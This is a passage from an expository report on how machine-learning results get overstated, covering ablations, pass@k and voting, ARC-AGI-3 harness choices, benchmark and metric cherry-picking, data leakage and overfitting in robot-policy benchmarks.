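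| Policy's visual network | Pretrained frozen network | Random frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Random | 71.2% | 84.4% |

With a random policy network, pretraining the frozen network lowers success by 13 points. Someone who replaced only the frozen network in the full system would miss this effect and conclude that its pretraining makes no difference.

Researchers who can't test every combination of components can test pairs that seem to do similar jobs. They can also measure each component's effect twice, by adding it to the baseline and by removing it from the full system. If the two effects differ a lot, the components interact.

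An ablated system also needs its own tuning, because without it the ablation tends to exaggerate the importance of the removed component. Suppose the full system scores 80% at its best learning rate, and removing a component that stabilises training drops the score to 70%. If a lower learning rate brings the reduced system back to 78%, the component adds 2 points, and the other 8 points of the drop came from a learning rate that suited only the full system. Even in their careful comparison, Yu and colleagues kept the weight of the prediction task fixed for each policy while changing the source of the descriptions, so some of the weaker variants might have done better with a different weight.

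### One answer, any of five, or the majority

Researchers can score a language model's repeated answers to the same question in at least three ways: they can count a single answer, give credit if any of *k* answers is correct (often written *pass@k*), or take a majority vote.

Suppose a test has three yes-or-no questions, which a model has an 80%, 40% and 10% chance, respectively, of answering correctly on a single attempt. If the model makes five independent attempts at a question, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, where *p* is the chance on a single attempt. A majority vote is correct if at least three of the five attempts are correct.

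| Question | One answer | Any of five correct | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*p* = 0.8) | 80% | 100.0% | 94.2% |
| Medium (*p* = 0.4) | 40% | 92.2% | 31.7% |
| Hard (*p* = 0.1) | 10% | 41.0% | 0.9% |
| Average | 43.3% | 77.7% | 42.3% |

The same model scores 43%, 78% or 42%, depending on how its answers are scored. A paper that counts its own method as correct when any of five answers is right, but allows the baseline only one answer, would show a 34-point gain even if the two models were identical.

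Voting helps on the easy question and hurts on the other two, because the model's most common answer to those two is wrong. Voting works better when wrong answers differ from each other, as they often do in mathematics. If no two wrong answers matched, two correct answers would win the vote, and the score on the medium question would rise from 32% to 66%.

Counting a problem as solved if any of five answers is correct makes sense when something, such as a proof checker or a program's tests, can pick out the correct one. Otherwise a user gets five answers and can't tell which to trust. The same issue arises in robotics when one policy may retry after dropping a cup. A policy that succeeds on 60% of single attempts would succeed 94% of the time if given three independent attempts.

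A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of attempts and the same scoring rule. It should also account for computation, since generating five answers takes about five times as much as generating one.

### One model, two test setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. A model plays through a *harness*, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

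Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026 with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, had published a fuller comparison for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
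|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences in the last column mean little. But the gap between the two harnesses is more than 35 points at every setting, far too large and consistent to be luck. The benefit of more effort also depends heavily on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points with the standard harness and less than one with the provider's, where scores are already near the ceiling.

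OpenAI had explained the likely reason in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

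Comparing scores from different harnesses makes progress between models look larger than it is. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model: 7.78% for GPT-5.6, from the standard harness, and 99.95% for GPT-6, from the provider's harness. The difference is about 92 points, but on the standard harness GPT-6 improved on GPT-5.6 by about 55.

The choice of harness can change which model scores highest. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% on the standard harness, 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On the ARC Prize page, where these models' scores appear to come from the providers' harnesses, GPT-6.2 scores 100% and Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%.

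OpenAI recommended comparing models with the settings that best match how people use them in its own products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize responded that its standardised runs keep comparisons fair. Both have a point. Identical software can favour one company's model because it may suit the way that model was trained, just as identical settings favoured some optimizers over others. But when each company uses its own software, the comparison is between combinations of model and software. ARC Prize now treats these as separate questions and reports both scores.

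A custom harness can also come with extra attempts. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program and plan with it. They reran every game that scored below 80 with a different model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better score. Suppose a game is equally likely to score 50 or 90 on any run. A single run would average 70, but this rule raises the average to 80 even if the rerun uses the same model and settings. Zeng and colleagues disclosed the rule, but their 99% is not comparable with a score from one run per game.

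### Claims about whole systems

Researchers sometimes reply that the source of a gain matters less because people use whole systems. A company that wants a robot to put cups on shelves will prefer the 75% policy to the 60% one, and may not care whether the data or the training method made the difference. *Troubling Trends* also grants that ablations can require too much computation, and are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

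That is a good defence of a claim about the system, such as "Our policy, trained on our larger dataset, succeeds 75% of the time, against 60% for the old policy", but not of the claim that "Our training method improves success by 15 points". Another laboratory that adopts the method without the larger dataset will probably gain about 2 points.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with one graphics card and nine hours. The entry combines a compressed open model, several agents, a custom memory arrangement and further training, and it is reasonable to report that system as a whole. But Frieder also concludes that the performance comes from many complementary choices and not from any single one. The total score alone can't establish this, because it could be just as high if one component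 had produced nearly all of the gain. Distinguishing the two cases requires runs with parts removed or swapped.

Elaborate systems don't always need all their parts. When ARC Prize (2026) announced the first milestone prizes for its ARC-AGI-3 competition, it noted that one entry got its best score with all of its extra components switched off.

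## Choosing the benchmarks and metrics that favour the method

A comparison can be fair on every benchmark in a results table and still mislead, because a paper's authors usually choose which benchmarks to include and how to score and average the results. If they make these choices after seeing the results, they can make a method that performs about as well as its competitors look clearly better.

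### Four wins out of ten

Suppose a new method and a baseline are equally good, and each has an even chance of scoring higher on any of ten independent benchmarks. If the researchers name four benchmarks in advance, the new method will win all four about 6% of the time. If they run all ten and then pick four, they only need four wins anywhere, and the probability of that is

1 − (1 + 10 + 45 + 120)/1024 ≈ 83%

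The numbers in brackets count the ways of getting zero, one, two and three wins. Researchers who choose benchmarks after seeing the results can therefore usually publish a table of four wins out of four for a method that is no better than its rival. If the gaps between the two methods on individual benchmarks vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best four will show an average lead of about 4.5 points.

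Much of the variation in a method's scores between benchmarks reflects real differences in performance, so it persists on a retest, whereas the gain from picking the best of many runs is luck and disappears. A policy may beat the baseline on every benchmark with cluttered shelves and lose on every one with open tables. If its developers report only the cluttered shelves, another laboratory can repeat the tests and get the same scores, even though the policy is not better than the baseline at manipulation in general.

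Jiang and colleagues built a robot policy that shows how large these differences can be. It has only about 90 million parameters and had no large-scale pretraining on robot data. It looks up each task by number and can't read instructions.

| Benchmark | Small policy | Best published score |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, spatial tasks | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
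| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | 0.0% | 97.9% |

A paper that tested this policy only on LIBERO's spatial tasks could truthfully report that the policy nearly matches the state of the art. LIBERO is widely used. Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers that reported results on it in March 2026 alone.

### How many methods could come first

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a large public collection of datasets for classifying sequences of measurements. It includes a demonstration of a deliberately silly method that deletes the first quarter of every sequence and compares the rest in the standard way. The method beat the baseline on all 20 hand-picked datasets, but tests on the whole archive confirmed that it was a bad idea. A reader who sees only the 20 results has almost no way to tell whether the researchers chose those datasets before or after running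 the experiments.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can change the ranking of serious forecasting methods. They tested 13 methods, from simple statistical rules to deep networks, on what they call 13 standard datasets, though their table lists 14. They then ranked the methods on subsets of different sizes and checked which ones could rank first.

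Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets. With four datasets chosen to favour it, 46% of the methods could rank first and 77% could rank in the top three. With three datasets, 54% could rank first and 92% in the top three. With six, 77% could still rank in the top three, although going from three datasets to six reduced the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%.

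Some methods gained much more from dataset selection than others. Two deep networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th depending on the dataset, so it was easy to find a subset that favoured them. Informer could still rank first on five chosen datasets, and TCN on six. ETS, a much older statistical method, was more consistent and shared the best median rank with the deep network NHITS.

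The effect was already known from language and vision benchmarks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked about 55 language models on four-task subsets of SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. The 70 possible subsets produced six different winners. Only about 11% of the models could win this way, far fewer than the 46% in forecasting, so a free choice of tasks doesn't let every method win. But almost 60 of the 70 subsets gave different orders for the top three.

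More recent measurements suggest that a small selection of tasks usually ranks agents much as the full benchmark does, but occasionally ranks them very differently. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared rankings from random subsets of tasks with rankings from the full benchmarks, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average correlations were reasonably high, but the worst subset of SciCode, a programming benchmark, gave −0.19. A researcher who tries many subsets can look for one whose ranking differs this much from the full benchmark's.

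In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) put 44 robot policies and the tasks of four simulated benchmarks on one scale. They then hid a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its results on the others. The predictions ranked pairs of policies correctly 71–85% of the time. Success on one benchmark does carry over to others, but the ranking was wrong often enough that the choice of benchmark can still change which policy looks better.

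It is harder to establish how often researchers exploit this freedom. *GardenBench* (2026) repeats a common complaint that companies publish the benchmarks on which their language models do well and omit the rest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for a similar bias by estimating models' abilities separately from 9 benchmarks that leading companies had publicised and 10 that they had not. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also counted a benchmark as publicised if any company had ever reported a score on it, which would hide one company's omissions.

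### How one lucky flag becomes a near-perfect score

Researchers can also choose the formula that turns results into a score. Roque and colleagues used a common measure of forecasting error called SMAPE, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the true value. If the true value is 100, a forecast of 150 counts as a 40% error and a forecast of 50 as a 67% error. A method that tends to forecast too high therefore looks better under SMAPE than under a measure that weights both errors equally.

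A more extreme case comes from *anomaly detection*, the search for unusual stretches in a series of measurements, such as the temperature of a motor. Researchers usually score a detector with F1, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged readings that really are anomalous, with *recall*, the share of anomalous readings that the detector flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

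Many papers first apply *point adjustment*, a rule that *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) traces to work by Xu and colleagues in 2018. If the detector flags at least one reading in an anomalous stretch, every reading in that stretch counts as flagged. The reasoning is that one alert may be enough to make an operator look at the machine.

Suppose a series has 20 readings, and readings 9 to 16 are anomalous. A fairly accurate detector flags readings 7 to 14, starting and stopping two readings early. A random guess flags readings 3 and 12.

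| | Plain F1 | Point-adjusted F1 | Adjusted only if at least half the stretch is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful detector | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Blind guess | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

With point adjustment, the guesser's single hit becomes eight correct readings against one false alarm, and the guess beats the careful detector. This takes little luck, since two readings picked at random would score at least 0.94 about 65% of the time. Longer anomalies are even easier to hit. Randomly flagging 2% of readings will catch at least one reading of a 100-reading anomaly 87% of the time.

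In 2022 Kim and colleagues showed that random scores could earn a nearly perfect F1 this way, and researchers have since proposed many replacements. The last column of the table uses one of them, PA%K, with K set to 50. PA%K adjusts a stretch only if the detector flagged at least K% of it. Setting K to 0 gives ordinary point adjustment, and setting it to 100 requires the detector to flag every reading in the stretch. Researchers could still pick a K that suits their detector, so *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) computes the area under the F1 curve across all values of K. Other variants, reviewed in *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), give credit only if the detector flags one of the first few readings of an anomaly.

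In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested the replacement metrics with random detectors on six benchmarks. The main candidates were PA%K, affiliation-F1 (which measures how close in time the flags are to real anomalies), and two families of metrics that don't depend on a single alarm threshold. One family is based on precision and recall, and the other on ROC curves, which plot the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal readings flagged.

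With one run per detector, all of these metrics worked fairly well. Lyu counted how often a random detector scored at least nine-tenths as high as the best real one. This happened on no more than 11% of series with affiliation-F1, 5% with the ROC metrics, and 2% with PA%K and the precision-recall metrics. But when Lyu kept the best of several random runs, the weaker metrics failed again. Lyu considers a metric easy to game if random detectors score this well on more than a quarter of all series. Affiliation-F1 passed that threshold with only three runs, and the ROC metrics passed it with about nine to eleven. The share barely changed for PA%K and the precision-recall metrics, except on one benchmark with a large number of runs. Lyu recommends using the precision-recall metrics and reporting either single-run scores or how many runs the researchers tried.

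Another remedy is to subtract what guessing would earn. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows this correction from research on clustering:

adjusted score = (score − average random score) / (perfect score − average random score)

If a random detector averages 0.6 and a new one scores 0.8 out of a possible 1, the adjusted score is 0.5. An adjusted score of zero means the detector did no better than chance.

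### Averages, scales and missing tasks

Two researchers can name different winners from the same table of results if they average the scores differently. Scores in Atari video games range from single digits to hundreds of thousands, so researchers usually convert them to a scale on which random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Suppose method A scores 50%, 90% and 3,000% on three games, and method B scores 100%, 120% and 400%. Method A has the higher mean, 1,047% against 207%, but method B has the higher median and wins two of the three games. Dehghani and colleagues note that a few games, such as Atlantis, dominate the mean in this way. The median has the opposite weakness, since a method could fail completely on nearly half the games without lowering it.

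Averaging percentage changes can also make a method look better. Suppose a new method cuts the error rate on an easy task from 2% to 1% and raises it on a hard task from 20% to 24%. The average error rate rises from 11% to 12.5%. But the relative changes are −50% and +20%, so the researchers could report that their method "reduces error by 15% on average".

An average also gives extra weight to tasks that resemble each other. VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks, includes two that use the same images, one for counting objects and one for judging distance. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a model to relate two or more pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this favours transformers, which can compare the texts directly, over other designs.

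Dropping a single task from a benchmark can change which model wins. Dehghani and colleagues re-ranked 11 efficient versions of the transformer on Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long inputs. In two of the four cases they show with one task left out, a different model came first. The overall winner was not the best on any of the five individual tasks they list, so a paper that reported only one of those tasks would have ranked another model first.

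### Three robot leaderboards

A public leaderboard limits some of this freedom because the organisers choose the tasks and the scoring rule, but a robotics company can still choose which leaderboard to mention. In June 2026, Chris Paxton compared three robotics leaderboards in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* and found no policy that dominated all three.

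| | RoboLab-120 | RoboArena | MolmoSpaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tests | 120 simulated tasks, all picking things up and placing them | Varied tasks on one type of physical arm, mostly pick-and-place | Household tasks in a wide range of simulated rooms |
| Who runs the tests | NVIDIA staff | Volunteers in several laboratories, who compare two policies at a time | Entrants, using software from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) |
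| How it ranks policies | Success rate | A rating computed from the pairwise comparisons | Success rate |
| Leading entries in May or June 2026 | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, then π0.5 and DreamZero | Spirit v1.6, then Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and DreamZero | Included TiPToP, a planning system |

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to test policies trained on real-world recordings, so that a policy could not do well merely by fitting the simulator. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread the evaluation over many real laboratories instead of standardising it. Its volunteers did not always finish the comparisons they were assigned, so the RoboArena site now marks policies that have few results.

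The RoboArena and RoboLab-120 leaderboards disagree partly because they include different policies. Spirit v1.6, from a Chinese start-up, led RoboArena with 1,924 points to 1,881 for NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*, but it was not on RoboLab-120. The two NVIDIA policies near the top of both leaderboards, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and DreamZero, were in the same order on each.

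*Achieving SOTA on the MolmoSpaces benchmark with Inference-Time Search* (Kumar, 2026) reports a 46.1% success rate for TiPToP, which plans its movements explicitly with the help of pretrained models instead of learning a policy from demonstrations. This is nearly double the next best result among approaches not trained on data from MolmoBot, Ai2's household benchmark. The title omits that restriction.

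Other comparisons found better agreement. *RoboLab* reports the same order as RoboArena for the four policies with results on both. But their success rates on RoboLab-120 were 28.0%, 15.5%, 5.0% and 3.4%, and the first two gaps are wide enough that most reasonable tests would produce the same order there. *MESA* (2026), another simulated benchmark, also broadly matched RoboArena, except that two policies in the middle swapped places. So the leaderboards are fairly good at separating strong policies from weak ones, but a claim to slightly outperform a close rival may hold on only one of them.

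Even a single leaderboard can rank the same policies in several ways. On 5 December 2026, the policy Lakeside was third overall on NVIDIA's page for RoboLab-120, with 51.0%, but seventh on procedural tasks, such as stacking and reorienting objects. BiMind v0.5 was fourth overall but second on relational tasks, which involve counting and spatial relationships. In June, Paxton had noted that DreamZero overtook π0.5 on complex tasks alone. On the December page, DreamZero leads on those tasks by 24 successes to 23 in 170 trials.

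Laboratories sometimes do well on benchmarks they built themselves. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy led the company's RoboLab-120 benchmark in June, and Ai2 reports that its MolmoAct 2 model averaged 20.6% on its MolmoBot benchmark, against 10.3% for π0.5. This can happen without cheating, since a laboratory will naturally build a benchmark for the problems it is working on. The advantage may not last. By December, ten other entries had passed Cosmos3-Nano-Policy on RoboLab-120.

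### When a short list is reasonable

No method suits every benchmark. Yang, Goh and colleagues found that language models controlling a robot scored 12 points higher than predicted on one benchmark's open-ended tasks and 9 points lower on its long ones, though they tested only three models. It is not dishonest for a paper on open-ended instructions to concentrate on open-ended tasks. Dehghani and colleagues note that averaging over a broad set of tasks favours models that do fairly well on everything, although a user may need one that does a single job very well.

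Running every benchmark in full also takes a lot of resources. Based on the data that Yang, Goh and colleagues collected, a policy would need roughly 20,000 simulated trials to complete all four of their benchmarks, and only 25 of the 44 policies had results on more than one. Trials on physical robots take even more resources. Researchers who can't run a full benchmark can reduce the risk of favouring their own method by fixing a rule for choosing tasks before they see any of their results. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* reports good results from choosing tasks of medium difficulty. The worst correlation between that rule's ranking and the full ranking was 0.56, compared with −0.19 for random selection.

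Reviewers cause some of the selective reporting they complain about. Dehghani and colleagues describe common objections that a method "was not evaluated on X or Y dataset" or is not the best on dataset Z. If one loss can get a paper rejected, authors have a strong reason to leave it out. Yet a method with an 80% chance of winning on each of ten independent benchmarks would win on all ten only about 11% of the time. A reviewer who sees ten wins out of ten should therefore wonder whether other benchmarks were left out, and a table that includes two losses is often better evidence.

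### Checking the choice

The quickest way to spot missing benchmarks is to list those used in three or four earlier papers on the same problem, including the papers that introduced the main baselines. If most of them report results on the same six datasets and the new paper reports only four of those, readers can look for the other two in the appendix or ask the authors about them. A missing benchmark is more suspicious if the authors used it in their own previous paper, or if their code contains a script for running it.

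Readers can also look for a stated reason for the choice of benchmarks. They can check a rule such as "We use the five datasets with more than 10,000 examples" by applying it to the full collection, but they can't check "We evaluate on several representative datasets". If a paper uses a different metric from the one its benchmark normally reports, it should explain why and give the usual score as well. When a paper lists results for every task, readers can recompute the overall score using the median or leaving out one task at a time, and see whether the same method still comes first.

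## High scores from leaked or memorised test material

Researchers use a test score to estimate how well a method will do on new cases. The estimate will be too high if the model was trained on the test cases or close copies of them.

### How a random split can leak

Suppose researchers want a model to predict from a photo whether a robot's grip on a cup will hold. They record 500 grasps and photograph each one twice, a moment apart, which gives them 1,000 photos in nearly identical pairs. The cup slips in half of the grasps. The researchers randomly assign 800 photos to the training set and 200 to the test set.

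About 160 of the 200 test photos (80%) will have a twin in the training set. A model that has only memorised the training photos can label those 160 correctly by copying each twin's label, and it will get about 20 of the other 40 right by chance. It therefore scores about 90%, although it would score only about 50% on new grasps.

Leakage can reverse a comparison. Suppose a simpler model can't memorise photos but has learned a rule that works 70% of the time. It will score 20 points lower than the memorising model on the leaked test, even though it is 20 points more accurate on new grasps. The researchers can prevent this by splitting the data by grasp, so that both photos of a grasp go into the same set.

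### Eight kinds of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious link between a model's inputs and the correct answer, created by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The paper distinguishes eight types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score a model on its own training data |
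| Joint preparation | They fill in missing values using training and test records together |
| Joint selection of inputs | They use all the records to pick the most predictive measurements |
| Duplicates | Both sets contain the same record |
| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from whether the patient takes drugs for it |
| Data from the future | The training data include later dates than the test data |
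| Related records | Both sets contain tissue images from the same patient |
| Unrepresentative test set | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism, often the hardest to diagnose |

Selecting inputs using the training and test records together is a leak that is easy to overlook because the model itself never trains on the test records. Suppose a study has 10,000 random measurements from each of 50 patients, none of them related to the diagnosis. The strongest correlation between a measurement and the diagnosis will usually exceed 0.5 by luck. If the researchers select that measurement using all 50 patients and only then split the data, the correlation will tend to appear in the test set too.

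Unlike the usual forms of leakage, an unrepresentative test set gives the model no information about the test, so a cleaner split between training and test data won't fix it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work didn't count this as leakage, but they include it because it also leads researchers to overestimate a model's performance.

### Hundreds of papers, and four on civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews across 17 scientific fields. These reviews found leakage affecting 294 papers. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Princeton University), covered 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 affected papers when they last updated it in May 2024.

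These totals don't show how common leakage is. Reviewers found problems in 18 of 122 papers in one review of neuroimaging, 39 of 50 in one of radiology, and 156 of 171 in one of research on law. Researchers are also more likely to publish a review if they have found errors. But most reviewers read the papers and not the code, so they will have missed some leaks.

Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage can change a conclusion. Several papers had reported that complex models such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers, 12 of which focused on predicting civil war, used a separate test set and shared all their code and data.

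Four of the 12 papers had leaks, and they were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two had incorrectly reused a dataset whose missing values had been filled in, and the fourth had used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs.

With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random case in which war began than to a random case in which it didn't. The leaks had affected both kinds of model, but the complex models had gained more because they can fit accidental patterns more easily.

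Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence about the four papers is strong because they reran the analyses instead of just pointing out possible flaws. Such errors are also hard to spot. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught any of these by reading the papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors fill in a 21-question form about possible leaks. They found that the form would have exposed the leaks in all four papers, though they already knew what the leaks were when they tried it. Readers still need the code to check the answers.

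### Test questions in the training text

Kapoor and Narayanan studied scientists who apply machine learning to their own data. Researchers who develop new methods usually compare them on shared benchmarks with a fixed test set, which prevents some of these mistakes. But developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which may include the benchmark's questions and answers, a problem called *contamination*. Developers can search the training text for exact copies of a question, but paraphrases and translations are much harder to find.

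A language benchmark can also contain leakage from the start. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work on popular question-answering datasets, in which most test questions had their answer or a close paraphrase in the official training set. Models scored much worse on the remaining questions.

Comparing results on older and newer questions can provide a rough check for contamination. In a 2025 re-test of small mathematics models by Hochlehnert and colleagues, six models gained an average of 4.4 points over their common starting model on AIME 2024 and 2.9 points on the newer AIME 2025. Contamination could explain the larger gain on the older test, but so could a difference in difficulty, and a gap of 1.5 points is well within chance for tests this small.

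Stronger evidence requires many new questions of the same difficulty, or a direct search of the training data. Outsiders can rarely do that search because most companies don't publish their training text.

### A robot policy that cannot read

Even if nothing has leaked, a model can also do well on a test without having the ability that people think it measures. Jiang and colleagues mention an early benchmark for answering questions about images, where a program could get 87% of the questions beginning "Do you see a ..." right by always answering yes.

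The researchers used four diagnostic tests to look for similar weaknesses in five simulated robot benchmarks: LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0. One test checked whether the small policy from the previous section could match much larger ones. That policy combines a pretrained image encoder with a small network that outputs movements. LIBERO uses the same instructions in training and testing, so the policy needs only a task number instead of the instruction text.

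| LIBERO suite | Small policy, best checkpoint | Small policy, final checkpoint | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 94.8% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 88.0% | 98.8% |

Jiang and colleagues picked the small policy's best checkpoint by its test score, which put it within a point of the record on three of the four suites. With the final checkpoint, only the Object suite is that close. They disclose this and point out that LIBERO has no separate validation set, so any team could do the same. Even the final checkpoints averaged 95.1%, which would impress anyone who thought LIBERO tested whether a policy understands instructions.

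On CALVIN, a policy has to carry out chains of five tasks at a table. The small policy completed an average of 3.24 tasks per chain in the most commonly used version. This was more than the 2.48 of the much larger RoboFlamingo but well below the record of 4.78. On the other three benchmarks, the small policy was far behind the best policies.

The audit does not show that policies with high LIBERO scores lack general ability. Jiang and colleagues compare the benchmark to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answers. Good drivers pass it too, so a pass doesn't show whether someone can drive well or has only memorised the answers.

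### What two averages can prove

Jiang and colleagues also checked how many claims of a new record were statistically significant. This is difficult because a paired test needs the outcome of every trial, and most papers report only an average.

Jiang and colleagues considered every pattern of successes and failures that could have produced the two published averages, and calculated two cutoffs. A lead below the lower cutoff is not significant under any of these patterns, while a lead above the upper cutoff is significant under all of them. Between the cutoffs, the averages alone aren't enough to determine whether the lead is significant.

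A LIBERO suite has ten tasks with 50 trials each. At the 5% level, the test used in the audit counts a lead as significant if

extra successes > 1.66 × √*Q*

where *Q* is roughly the number of trials on which one policy succeeded and the other failed. Suppose the old policy succeeded in 475 of 500 trials, or 95%.

- **Lower cutoff.** The most favourable case is that the new policy succeeds wherever the old one did. With two extra successes, *Q* is about 2 and the lead would have to exceed 2.3, so it isn't significant. With three, *Q* is about 3 and the lead has to exceed 2.9, so it is. The lower cutoff is three successes, or 0.6 points.
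- **Upper cutoff.** The least favourable case is that the two policies never fail on the same trial. If the new policy succeeds 485 times, the old one's 25 failures and the new one's 15 make *Q* about 40. The lead would have to exceed 10.5, and it is only 10. With 486 successes, the lead of 11 is enough. The upper cutoff is therefore 11 successes, or 2.2 points.

The upper cutoff can be almost impossible to reach when the old policy's success rate is close to 100%. If the old policy succeeded in 495 of 500 trials, a new one would need a perfect score to guarantee significance from the averages alone.

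Only 19.8% of the record claims on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv were provably significant in this sense, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The other LIBERO claims may still be true. Authors whose results fall between the cutoffs could show whether those results are significant by publishing the outcome of every trial. Jiang and colleagues also note that the percentages for RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 are higher partly because fewer papers have reported results on them, so their records are further apart.

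The method compares each new policy with the best earlier policy listed in the same paper, so a paper that left out the strongest one could still pass.

### Moving the blocks

If hundreds of groups tune their policies on the same benchmark, the policies may gradually specialise in it. Jiang and colleagues call this *creeping overfitting* and distinguish two forms. A policy may fit the exact test cases or the narrow range of conditions they come from.

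In CALVIN's training data, the blocks on the table can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always starts them in the same positions. Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions from the training range and changed nothing else.

| Policy | Tasks completed, official positions | Tasks completed, new positions | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 25% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 23% |
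| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 21% |

The share of chains that X-VLA completed in full fell from 70.9% to 45.9%. The policies had trained on blocks throughout this range, so the fall can't be due to positions outside the training range. Some of the new positions may be harder to reach, but even then the official score overstates how well the policies handle the whole range.

As Jiang and colleagues point out, later policies' scores fell more in absolute terms, but the relative falls were similar, so three policies provide little evidence that overfitting is getting worse. The policies' ranking also stayed the same.

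In SimplerEnv, which simulates real robot setups, the researchers changed a task in which the robot stacks a green block on a yellow one. They tested each policy in 288 trials per condition.

| Condition | CogACT-Base | InternVLA-M1 | Dexbotic | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official task | 20.8% | 25.3% | 44.8% | 59.7% |
| Yellow on green | 9.7% | 16.0% | 47.6% | 53.1% |
| Blocks start on a support | 22.2% | 20.8% | 27.4% | 31.3% |
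| New block and arm positions | 10.8% | 16.0% | 38.9% | 55.6% |

All three changes resemble situations in the training data. For example, 30 training demonstrations put yellow on green and 41 put green on yellow. The two weaker policies did much worse when the colours were reversed, while the two stronger ones did worst with raised blocks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so the policies may act as if every block is on the table.

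There was much less evidence that policies had fitted the exact test cases. Jiang and colleagues used LIBERO's own software to generate fresh starting positions and ran 10,000 trials for each of three policies. One policy's success rate fell by 0.62 points, another's fell by 0.14, and the third's rose by 0.30. New task sequences on CALVIN changed the average number of completed tasks by at most 0.11.

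Image recognition has a similar history. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Recht and colleagues, who built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. The ranking of models remained largely unchanged, even though researchers had been reusing the original test set for years, so reuse seems to do less damage to rankings than one might fear. The larger problem is that people take a high score as evidence that a model will succeed in a much wider range of conditions. When other researchers distorted the test images, accuracy fell sharply.

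### Training beside the test

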